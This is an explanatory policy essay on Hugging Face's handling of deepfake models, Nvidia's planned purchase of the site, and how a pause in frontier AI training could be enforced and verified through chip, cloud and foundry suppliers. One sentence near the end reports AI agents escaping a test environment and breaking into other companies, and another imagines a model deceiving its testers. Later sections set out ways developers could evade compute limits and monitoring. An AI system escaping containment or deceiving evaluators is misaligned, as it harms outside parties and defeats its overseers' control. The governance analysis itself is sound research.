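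Hugging Face would first have to find the files. It relies heavily on reports from users, and about 80% of the repositories have a blank or missing description, so few users will come across them by searching. But the archive has to publish its links for visitors to use them, so Hugging Face's staff can follow them too. Wang and colleagues also suggest that hosts share digital fingerprints of the models they remove. A fingerprint identifies an exact copy even if it has been renamed, but not an altered version.

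Deleting whole repositories would also remove a lot of other material. Two of them contain the same 9,982 files, and the study's keywords identified only 365 of these as the kind of model being studied. Some of the rest may be harmful models that the keywords missed, but many are presumably ordinary art styles. Hugging Face could delete only the matching files, which is fairer but takes longer.

The uploaders would then look for another host, which they could probably find as easily as the spammers did. But storage costs money, and volunteers who now store large archives for free might not want to pay. A refusal by Hugging Face would therefore probably reduce casual access for some months and make old models harder to find. To keep them hard to find, Hugging Face and other hosts would have to check again whenever the archive added links.

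Some users don't need to download a model, because two companies run the models on their own servers for customers. Wang and colleagues found 3,930 of the models available this way. These companies are easier to influence than the archive, since they sell a continuing service and presumably want to keep accepting card payments.

### Hugging Face's rules on paper and in practice

Hugging Face's first terms of service, from 2021, allowed it to remove anything at its discretion but contained few rules. After the GPT-4chan dispute, it published guidelines for comments and discussions, but for models it only asked the public for suggestions. In June 2023 it put models, comments and discussions under one policy. The prohibited content now included malware, content that promotes weapons development, sexual content without the consent of the people represented, and anything else published without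 their consent.

Hugging Face's rule on models of real people was stricter than Civitai's policy before May 2025. Hawkins and colleagues compared the two sites by hand-labelling 15,349 models from two popular families, Stable Diffusion and Flux. They judged 197 of the 5,158 on Hugging Face to be deepfake models (4%), compared with 1,884 of the 10,191 on Civitai (18%). The samples aren't quite alike, because Civitai's contained only LoRAs, the usual format for deepfakes. Hugging Face's rule may have discouraged some uploaders, but Civitai was also the site where people looked for such models.

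None of the descriptions that Hawkins and colleagues examined mentioned consent, so all 197 models probably broke Hugging Face's rules. People downloaded them about 78,000 times a month. The thousands of models re-uploaded after Civitai's ban broke the same rules. Kamachee and colleagues, citing 404 Media, report that some stayed up for nearly five months despite several requests to remove them.

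Hugging Face has also removed models that many people would defend. In August 2023 it received a request to take down a model that generated singing in an imitation of Xi Jinping's voice. Staff agreed because the underlying software's licence prohibited political use. The company later said the rights holder had made the request, but Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether officials were behind it. GitHub, a site for sharing software, had received similar requests from Chinese authorities in 2021 and apparently refused to remove the material worldwide.

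A host's staff can check a licence by reading it. To enforce a consent rule, they have to work out whom a model depicts and whether that person agreed, which is hard if the model's page is blank. But a model named after a well-known actress is an easy case, and the host could search for thousands of famous names.

Hugging Face probably had too little reason to make the effort. It earns money from paid services, such as renting out hardware to run models, not from the free storage the uploaders used. A card company that threatened all of Hugging Face's payments would also affect businesses and researchers with no connection to deepfakes. Civitai was an easier target because explicit images were a large part of what its users wanted.

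### What Nvidia is buying

Nvidia, which has a strong interest in open models, may soon own Hugging Face. On 3 September 2026 it agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. According to TechRadar's *'The planets aligned'*, about $1 billion of this is stock to retain staff, and the rest values Hugging Face at more than twice the $4.5 billion of its 2023 funding round. Nvidia also invested in that round.

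*NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) reports that Hugging Face has more than 18 million users and 3 million models. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promises that the site will stay open to models "from every model builder", will continue to support other companies' chips and clouds, and will not require anyone to use Nvidia hardware. He lists safety and model evaluation among the things Nvidia could help improve, but gives no rule for when the site should remove a model.

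Open models are good for Nvidia's business because companies that download them usually run them on Nvidia's chips. Customers of closed models have less need to buy their own chips, and some of the largest closed developers are reducing their dependence on Nvidia. Jolyen notes in *Jensen Huang’s Resignation Raises Questions Over Nvidia’s Open AI Strategy* that Google and OpenAI are developing their own processors, which makes the businesses and governments that run open models more valuable as customers.

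Nvidia's incentive to remove a model depends on the model. A LoRA for making fake nudes of an actress adds almost nothing to chip sales, and it could embarrass a company that needs the government's goodwill for its export licences, so Nvidia might well remove such models faster than Hugging Face has. But if someone showed that a powerful general-purpose model run by thousands of companies could help an amateur make a biological weapon, removing it might cost Nvidia hardware sales. The loss would be modest if those companies moved to another open model on the same chips, but much larger if the discovery led governments to restrict open weights in general.

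Nvidia has lobbied against such restrictions. In July 2026 Huang shared an open letter that he had co-written and 25 companies had signed. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* reports that the signatories asked the US government not to put undue limits on open-weight models, arguing that these models widen access to AI, increase competition and give businesses more control. Hugging Face and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, run two of the most important general-purpose hosts, and both signed. They could still remove dangerous models voluntarily, but removing a model as too dangerous to share would weaken their case against government limits.

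Nvidia doesn't own Hugging Face yet and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026) relayed a late-October Reuters report that the US Justice Department was asking how the deal would affect competition. Officials wanted to know whether Nvidia would gain control of a basic distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The inquiry accompanied an older investigation into Nvidia's conduct and may lead to nothing. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) expected European authorities to examine the deal as well. When Huang resigned in November, Delangue said that Hugging Face would keep supporting open-source AI whoever ran Nvidia.

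These inquiries concern competition, but their outcome could affect safety. Nvidia publishes its own open models, Nemotron, so if it owned Hugging Face, removing a competitor's model on safety grounds would raise the same suspicion as a cloud company cutting off a rival laboratory. If regulators approved the purchase on condition that Nvidia treat all developers equally, Hugging Face would need published criteria and preferably an outside judge before it removed a major model. That would slow removals but make them easier to defend.

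The purchase could also make model hosting less concentrated. The Indian Express suggests that rival chipmakers, which use Hugging Face to test and distribute their work, may be less willing to rely on a site that Nvidia owns. If they moved their models to other hosts, more companies would have to take part in any future refusal.

### The case for policing open weights

The main argument for removing harmful models is that small obstacles stop many people. Kamachee and colleagues reject what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, that one company's safeguards are pointless once other companies have released similar models without them. They compare three generations of Stable Diffusion. Its developer, Stability AI, filtered adult images out of the second generation's training data, and users found that model poor at producing such images.

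| Generation | Adult images in training data | Sexual models built on it on Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | Yes | 37,075 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | Filtered out | 186 |
| SDXL | Not disclosed | 19,015 |

Users could have restored the missing ability to the second generation with enough retraining, but hardly anyone did. Removing a model from a host works the same way, because many people will give up if it no longer appears in an ordinary search. However, users who avoided the second generation could still use the first, and later SDXL. The comparison therefore shows that people prefer the easier option, but not that the total amount of abusive imagery fell.

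Hosts are also well placed to act because they can examine the model itself and know which account uploaded it. A small number of people do much of the uploading, so banning a few accounts could remove a lot of material. One user had published 975 of the celebrity models on Civitai.

Rules against intimate imagery are useful even when they only partly work. Each person who gives up looking for a model might otherwise have used it on a classmate or a colleague, so halving the number of users could prevent a great deal of harm. Partial success is much less useful against catastrophic misuse. If a model could help a small group cause a pandemic, a host would achieve little by deterring 99% of the people who wanted it, because the group most determined to get a copy would probably be among the remaining 1%.

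### The case against

Removing a model after publication is therefore a weak safeguard when the stakes are highest. In March 2023 someone leaked the weights of LLaMA, a language model that Meta had intended only for approved researchers. Copies spread over a peer-to-peer network within days, so no hosting company could have recalled them.

Hosts are also poor judges of dangerous capabilities. Hugging Face's policy prohibits content that "promotes" weapons development, which could apply to a model advertised for that purpose. A general-purpose model doesn't promote weapons development, even if it has dangerous capabilities in chemistry or biology. Experts would have to test for these capabilities in both the original model and its retrained versions, which Hugging Face can't do for 3 million models.

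Another objection is that strict hosts push people towards lax ones. Civitai had rules, staff and a way for people to request the removal of their likeness. The archive publishes no removal procedure, so a person who finds a model of herself there may have nobody to complain to. This is a real drawback, but if hosts never removed anything for fear of losing uploaders, their rules would have no effect.

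Private enforcement can also suppress things that should stay available, and the singing Xi Jinping may be an example. Researchers use open weights to study how models fail, and companies use them to avoid depending on a single supplier. A site that holds most of the world's open models could do a lot of damage by removing too many, especially if its owner had commercial reasons to favour some developers over others.

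These objections are much stronger for general-purpose models than for models whose only evident purpose is to make nude images of a particular woman. To find and remove the second kind, Hugging Face could enforce its existing policy, search for the names of frequent targets and exchange model fingerprints with Civitai and other hosts. These measures would remove some legitimate models by mistake, but an appeal process could restore them.

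A host has more influence over the most capable general-purpose models before the first download than after it. It could hold very large uploads for a few weeks while independent specialists tested them. Few developers can train models that large, so the number of tests would be manageable, although a size threshold would miss small models with a narrow but dangerous skill. A developer that objected could publish the weights on its own website. It would lose Hugging Face's audience at first, but would probably regain it when someone else uploaded a copy to Hugging Face, unless the same waiting period applied to every uploader.

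## A pause or slowdown in frontier training: who would have to agree

A host can slow the spread of a dangerous model, but only after someone has trained it. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would slow or stop frontier training itself. They directly target catastrophic AI risks, but no government has yet made any of them binding.

### What the proposals ask of suppliers

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading laboratories published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The tools are for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The request includes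 no task for chip or cloud companies.

Hardly any of the signatories worked for suppliers that don't also run a leading laboratory. A copy of the list made on the day of publication has 1,134 people (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta employed 1,116 of them, leaving 18 from all other employers, including Microsoft and Amazon. Google also designs chips and rents them out, but the 191 Google employees on the list signed as individuals. According to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi), only OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter as companies by the next day.

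In September, Anthropic's chief executive set out a fuller plan with three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). First, each laboratory would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI said it would do the same.

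In Amodei's plan, suppliers would mainly help hold back China by refusing Chinese customers, while evaluators would watch the American laboratories. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restrictions on sending China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. He also wants Congress to pass the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, according to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds principles for legislation, including speed limits on AI systems that build their own successors, but still calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable.

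The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the only one of these documents that a major chip supplier has signed. NDTV Profit reported that Nvidia, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI joined President Trump in signing it on 29 September. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. Press accounts describe internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. None of these would require Nvidia to stop selling chips to a lab or Google to stop renting them out.

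A draft treaty published in November 2025 by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, would give suppliers far more to do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Owners would have to put any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s in a monitored facility, and inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards. DeepSeek's V3 run of 2024 used three or four times the proposed limit, so the treaty would ban training at a scale that a mid-sized laboratory has already reached. No government or supplier has signed the draft.

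### Who supplies the leading developers

The table lists the main publicly known suppliers of eight developers, based on company announcements and press reports. Companies disclose only some of these arrangements, especially in China, and often change them.

| Developer | Who designs its chips | Who makes them | Whose data centres it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nvidia, AMD, itself with Broadcom | TSMC | Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, CoreWeave |
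| Anthropic | Amazon, Google, Nvidia | TSMC | Amazon, Google, Microsoft |
| Google | Itself with Broadcom | TSMC | Its own |
| Meta | Nvidia, AMD, itself | TSMC | Mostly its own |
| xAI | Nvidia | TSMC | Its own |
| ByteDance | Mainly Nvidia | TSMC | Its own, and rented ones abroad |
| Alibaba | Nvidia, itself | TSMC, a Chinese foundry | Its own |
| DeepSeek | Nvidia, Huawei | TSMC, SMIC | Its own |

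If all the large cloud companies refused to rent out computing power for frontier training, they could stop OpenAI and Anthropic, but Google, Meta and xAI would continue in their own data centres. A pause enforced only through cloud rental would therefore leave frontier training to the developers rich enough to own data centres, including Google, which would also be one of the cloud companies refusing to rent.

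Nvidia could stop xAI from expanding and would set back most other frontier developers. It has much less power over Google, which designs its own chips, or over Anthropic, which can use Amazon's and Google's.

All five American developers depend on TSMC and on the three companies that make high-bandwidth memory. TSMC might be a blocking set by itself, because Samsung has little proven capacity for the most advanced chips and moving a design to another foundry usually takes a year or more. All three memory makers would probably have to refuse to sell. If the largest developer needed 15% of the world's supply, Micron, the smallest of the three with about 18% of the market, could meet that need by dropping its other customers for the highest bidder.

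Chinese developers can also get processors from Huawei, which planned 600,000 for 2026. If each did 60% of the work of an H100, together they would equal 360,000 H100s, several times what xAI had in Colossus at the end of 2024. China would still be far behind in total computing power, so the American laboratories could probably slow down for some months without its agreement. Amodei relies on this lead, and on export controls to preserve it. A lasting worldwide limit would need Beijing's consent, because SMIC and Huawei could otherwise refuse to take part, and no American order could compel them.

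Neither the US nor the Chinese government seemed willing to agree to a slowdown in September. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump rejected one, and quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* calling Amodei's plan an attempt to "curb" China's AI development. The two countries have since agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline doesn't limit training, but inspectors would need a channel like it to settle disputes.

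### How soon a refusal would take effect

A cloud company can shut down a customer's training run within minutes, but the developer loses little work because it regularly saves copies of the partly trained model. If another provider has enough chips, the developer can load the latest copy there and continue. The shutdown therefore lasts only if the other large providers also refuse to host the run.

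Chips already installed would keep running if chip sales stopped. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that this total was growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach about 50 million at the end of 2026 and 165 million at the end of 2027. If all sales stopped at the end of 2026, the total would stay at about 50 million, or roughly 30% of what it would otherwise be a year later.

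Individual training runs could keep growing for some time. Suppose a developer has chips equal to 2 million H100s (an illustrative figure) and uses a tenth of them for its largest run and the rest for experiments and customers. The computing used in frontier runs has doubled about every six months, according to figures from Sastry and colleagues cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). The developer could keep to that pace by moving chips from other work to training. If it was willing to use half its chips for one run, it could go on for about 14 months before the halt affected its largest run, or about 20 months if it used all of them.

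A halt at the foundry would take even longer to have an effect, because an advanced chip spends several months in manufacture, packaging and assembly. If TSMC started no new wafers but four months' worth of chips were already in production, the world's total would rise from 50 million to about 74 million before levelling off.

A foundry's refusal to make chips would thus be the hardest for developers to avoid, but also the slowest to take effect. It is poorly suited to an emergency, such as a laboratory finding that its newest model is deceiving its testers. Cloud companies could act in time, but only against developers that rent their computing power. If a developer has its own data centre, the government would have to order the developer itself to stop.

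### What inspectors could verify

No government would hold back its own laboratories for long without evidence that others were doing the same. Ansari, an engineer at the University of Chester, reviewed the published proposals for checking and controlling AI hardware and sorted them into 20 mechanisms. He rated how ready each one is based on his own reading of the literature, without running tests or surveying experts.

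| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records, rough power monitoring, on-site inspection, classifying the workloads of cooperative operators |
| Near-term (engineering work, but no basic research) | Customer identity checks, chip registries, software that checks a chip's location |
| Needs research and development | Meters on the chip, cryptographic proof of how a model was trained, hardware off-switches |
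| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several parties approve |

Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are also the least mature, although by his own account on-site inspection is both ready and well suited to a treaty. What inspectors need depends on what the agreement bans. A halt in chip production is relatively easy to check, since satellite images and electricity use show whether a factory is running. Checking a ban on expanding data centres would require a registry and inspectors to count the chips.

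A limit on training that still lets companies serve their customers is much harder to check, because the same chips can train models and run them for customers. Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, using signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to disguise training. Power readings alone would miss a lot of training. BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training, an average of 150 kilowatts, which would be lost in the ordinary variation of a 100-megawatt site.

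A meter on the chip could count operations directly. In one design that Ansari describes, 10,000 small security blocks spread across the chip would each track an allowance that runs down with use. At 40,000 transistors each, they would take up 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. The H100 already has similar counters, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and whoever controls the chip's firmware can access them. The chip could also certify what software it ran, but existing versions of this approach can't yet cover a job spread over many chips, as every frontier run is.

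Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms need 18 months to four years of development, then four more years to become widespread. If work began at the end of 2026, they would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. He expects chipmaking to stay concentrated enough for governments to insist on such features until between 2032 and 2036.

A pause that froze chip sales would also disrupt this timetable, because meters reach data centres inside new chips. At recent growth rates, the chips installed by the end of 2026 would make up only 9% of the world's total two years later, so new designs could take over quickly. Under a freeze, the old unmetered chips would stay in the majority, so governments would have to let owners replace them with metered ones.

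A government that signed a treaty could also tamper with its own chips. Ansari thinks even a capable state could not alter thousands of chips one at a time, but he worries about a flaw inserted during design or manufacturing, which would affect every chip produced. He argues that the hardware need not be tamper-proof if tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find, which is roughly how international inspectors check nuclear material.

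### What weakens control over training

Better algorithms would loosen any fixed limit over time. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every year, then after three years a limit of 10²⁴ operations would allow a model as capable as one that needed 8 × 10²⁴ when the limit was set. Enforcers could lower the limit to keep up, but a lower limit would also restrict university researchers and ordinary businesses.

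Developers can also build on earlier work. Ansari describes how a developer could train a large model, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller one that falls below the threshold. Adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the computing used to train it. A pause that began today would leave all existing models available to build on, including those whose weights anyone can download.

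Spreading training over many sites makes it harder to detect. An analysis by the think tank RAND, cited by Ansari, shows that BLOOM's training could in theory have been split into 58 jobs of 10²² operations each. Start-ups have since trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents, over ordinary internet connections. In one project, INTELLECT-1, sites exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether these methods can keep up with the frontier. They also need at least as many chips as training at a single site, so they would undermine inspections of large data centres more than they would undermine a halt in chip production.

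Developers can also improve a model's performance without training it further. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, distinguishes two ways to do this: using more computing when the model runs, and building the model into a larger system with tools. It cites a model with 4 billion parameters that matched OpenAI's much stronger o3-mini after researchers had it combine many of its own attempts at an answer. Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to find a previously unknown software flaw. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability needing 10²⁶ operations of training might need only 10²⁴ if the model did more work on each answer.

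Such gains would continue during a pause in training, so capabilities would keep improving. However, a model that uses a hundred times as much computing per answer can serve only a hundredth as many people on the same chips, so anyone deploying it widely would still depend on cloud companies or a large stock of hardware. But a small group planning an attack may need only a few answers, and for that kind of risk, limiting what existing models will do matters more than limiting the next training run. Ansari finds that commercial technology already exists for 15 of 20 mechanisms for overseeing models in use, though none would be adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself.

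### Why competing suppliers can't simply agree to refuse

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a dilemma in which each laboratory may prefer that all of them slow down, but any one that slows alone falls behind. Suppliers could change this by jointly refusing to serve any laboratory that did not slow down with the others, but in the United States that could break competition law.

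The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts have long been hostile to agreements among competitors not to deal with someone. In the closest precedent, the Fashion Originators' Guild, a group of clothing and textile makers, refused in the 1930s to sell to shops that stocked copies of its members' designs. The Supreme Court ruled against the Guild in 1941, even assuming the copying was illegal, because the justices objected to private companies acting as their own enforcement agency. Cloud companies that agreed to cut off an unsafe laboratory would be acting in much the same way.

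A safety motive might not protect the suppliers' agreement under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a professional society that had stopped engineers from competing on price because, it argued, cheap work would endanger the public. The court held that the society could not defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself was unsafe. Suppliers could still argue that their agreement was narrow and did little harm to competition, but few would want to test that argument when customers harmed by the agreement can sue for three times their damages.

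Each supplier can generally refuse a customer on its own. The danger comes from coordination, including some arrangements that would make refusal more stable. For example, a cloud company could promise to refuse a laboratory if its two main competitors did the same. This would solve the problem of going first, but it would also offer those competitors something close to an agreement.

Memory makers have particular reason to be careful about agreeing to limit production. Samsung and Hynix, as SK hynix was then called, pleaded guilty in 2005 to fixing the price of memory chips and paid US fines of $300 million and $185 million. If they and Micron agreed to make less high-bandwidth memory for the sake of safety, prices would rise, and the agreement would look just like a cartel to outsiders.

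A government order avoids the problem, because companies that obey the same order don't have to agree with one another. The export controls on chips work this way. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. In a statement of 4 September published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the state lawmakers behind three AI safety laws called on the laboratories to set up a joint pacing framework immediately. Their encouragement would not protect the companies from federal law, because a state can shield private conduct only if it has a clear policy that displaces competition and actively supervises what the companies do.

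Congress could exempt agreements from antitrust law if a federal agency had approved them. It did something similar in the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this provision in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. The Attorney General has to find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. However, the act exists mainly to secure supplies for national defence, so a court might not accept an agreement to withhold them.

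*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) suggests that developers hire the same auditor to test their models and tell them when to pause, which would reduce the need for competitors to deal with one another. Cloud companies could also decide independently to follow one outside evaluator's findings. This is legally safer than a meeting of competitors, though a court could still see it as an agreement if they all signed up together. An American antitrust exemption would not bind European or Korean competition authorities, so a refusal to supply that included ASML or the memory makers would need approval in several jurisdictions.

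### What suppliers would lose

At its latest quarterly rate, Nvidia takes in about $430 billion a year from data centres. It could not conceal sales on that scale, so it would almost certainly obey an order to stop. The money matters more before an order is issued, because Nvidia could spend heavily and argue hard against one. The governments of Taiwan and South Korea would probably also resist a long halt, because TSMC and the memory makers matter so much to their economies.

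A limit on large training runs would cost suppliers much less than a halt in sales. Developers could use the freed chips to run models for customers, and demand for this has been growing. Suppliers might therefore accept a training limit to avoid a harsher restriction. They would lose more if the limit also made future models less attractive, since customers buy chips partly in expectation of those models.

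Cloud companies might accept a three-month pause but oppose a three-year one, because their deals with Anthropic give them a stake in continued growth. Anthropic owes Amazon minimum payments even for capacity it doesn't use, so Amazon might lose little during a short pause. During a long one, Anthropic could run short of the revenue it needs to make those payments, and Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic would fall in value.

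Elon Musk has suggested a form of slowdown that would barely affect suppliers. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports his argument that research is unlikely to slow, but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. This would reduce misuse by customers but would not prevent accidents inside a laboratory. In one serious accident in July, Axios reports, OpenAI's agents escaped a closed test environment and broke into at least two other companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said afterwards that developers might have to slow down so that society could prepare.

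### Whether a pause would entrench those already in front

Critics suspect the labs of wanting regulation that keeps out competitors. O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed the July letter, replies in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that every signatory he knows is sincere. He may well be right, but sincere people can still support a rule that protects their employers. A more useful question is which companies a particular rule would hold back.

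A freeze on chip sales would protect the leaders. A developer with chips equal to 2 million H100s would keep its hundredfold advantage over one with 20,000, because the smaller company could not buy more chips to narrow the gap. A cap on the size of training runs would limit the largest developers first and let others catch up. The cap is fairer to newcomers, but it is also the hardest version for inspectors to verify.

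China has stronger grounds to object than a start-up does. Amodei wants Beijing to cooperate on safety while the United States continues to deny it chips. If both countries then slowed down, China would be agreeing to stay behind. The MIRI draft is more equal because it applies the same limits and inspections to both countries. Washington could make such a deal more attractive by relaxing export controls as inspections proved reliable, but it would give up some of its ability to respond if China later withdrew.

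Governments could also abuse their enforcement powers. Sastry and colleagues warn that corrupt or oppressive officials might misuse tools such as chip registries. Countries without advanced chips or large data centres would have little say in the rules. The risk of abuse is greatest with remote off-switches, since whoever controlled them could shut down another country's hospitals and banks along with its laboratories. For this reason, Ansari considers remote disablement politically speculative, even if engineers can make it work.

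One reply is to require several governments to approve before anyone can use such a power. Nobody has built a prototype, and the designers would have to decide what happens when a government doesn't answer. Any member could block the system if silence counted as refusal, but if it counted as consent, a government would lose its veto whenever its connection failed.

Simpler safeguards are available for a pause that relies on cloud records and inspections. Legislators could exempt all but the largest runs, publish the criteria, let developers appeal to a court and give the rule an expiry date. An expiry date would limit the damage from a bad rule, but it would give developers and suppliers a reason to wait out the pause, and those with the most money could wait longest. Inspectors would also need real access, which may be hard to secure. thezvi argues that the laboratories are already giving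 embedded evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect their trade secrets.
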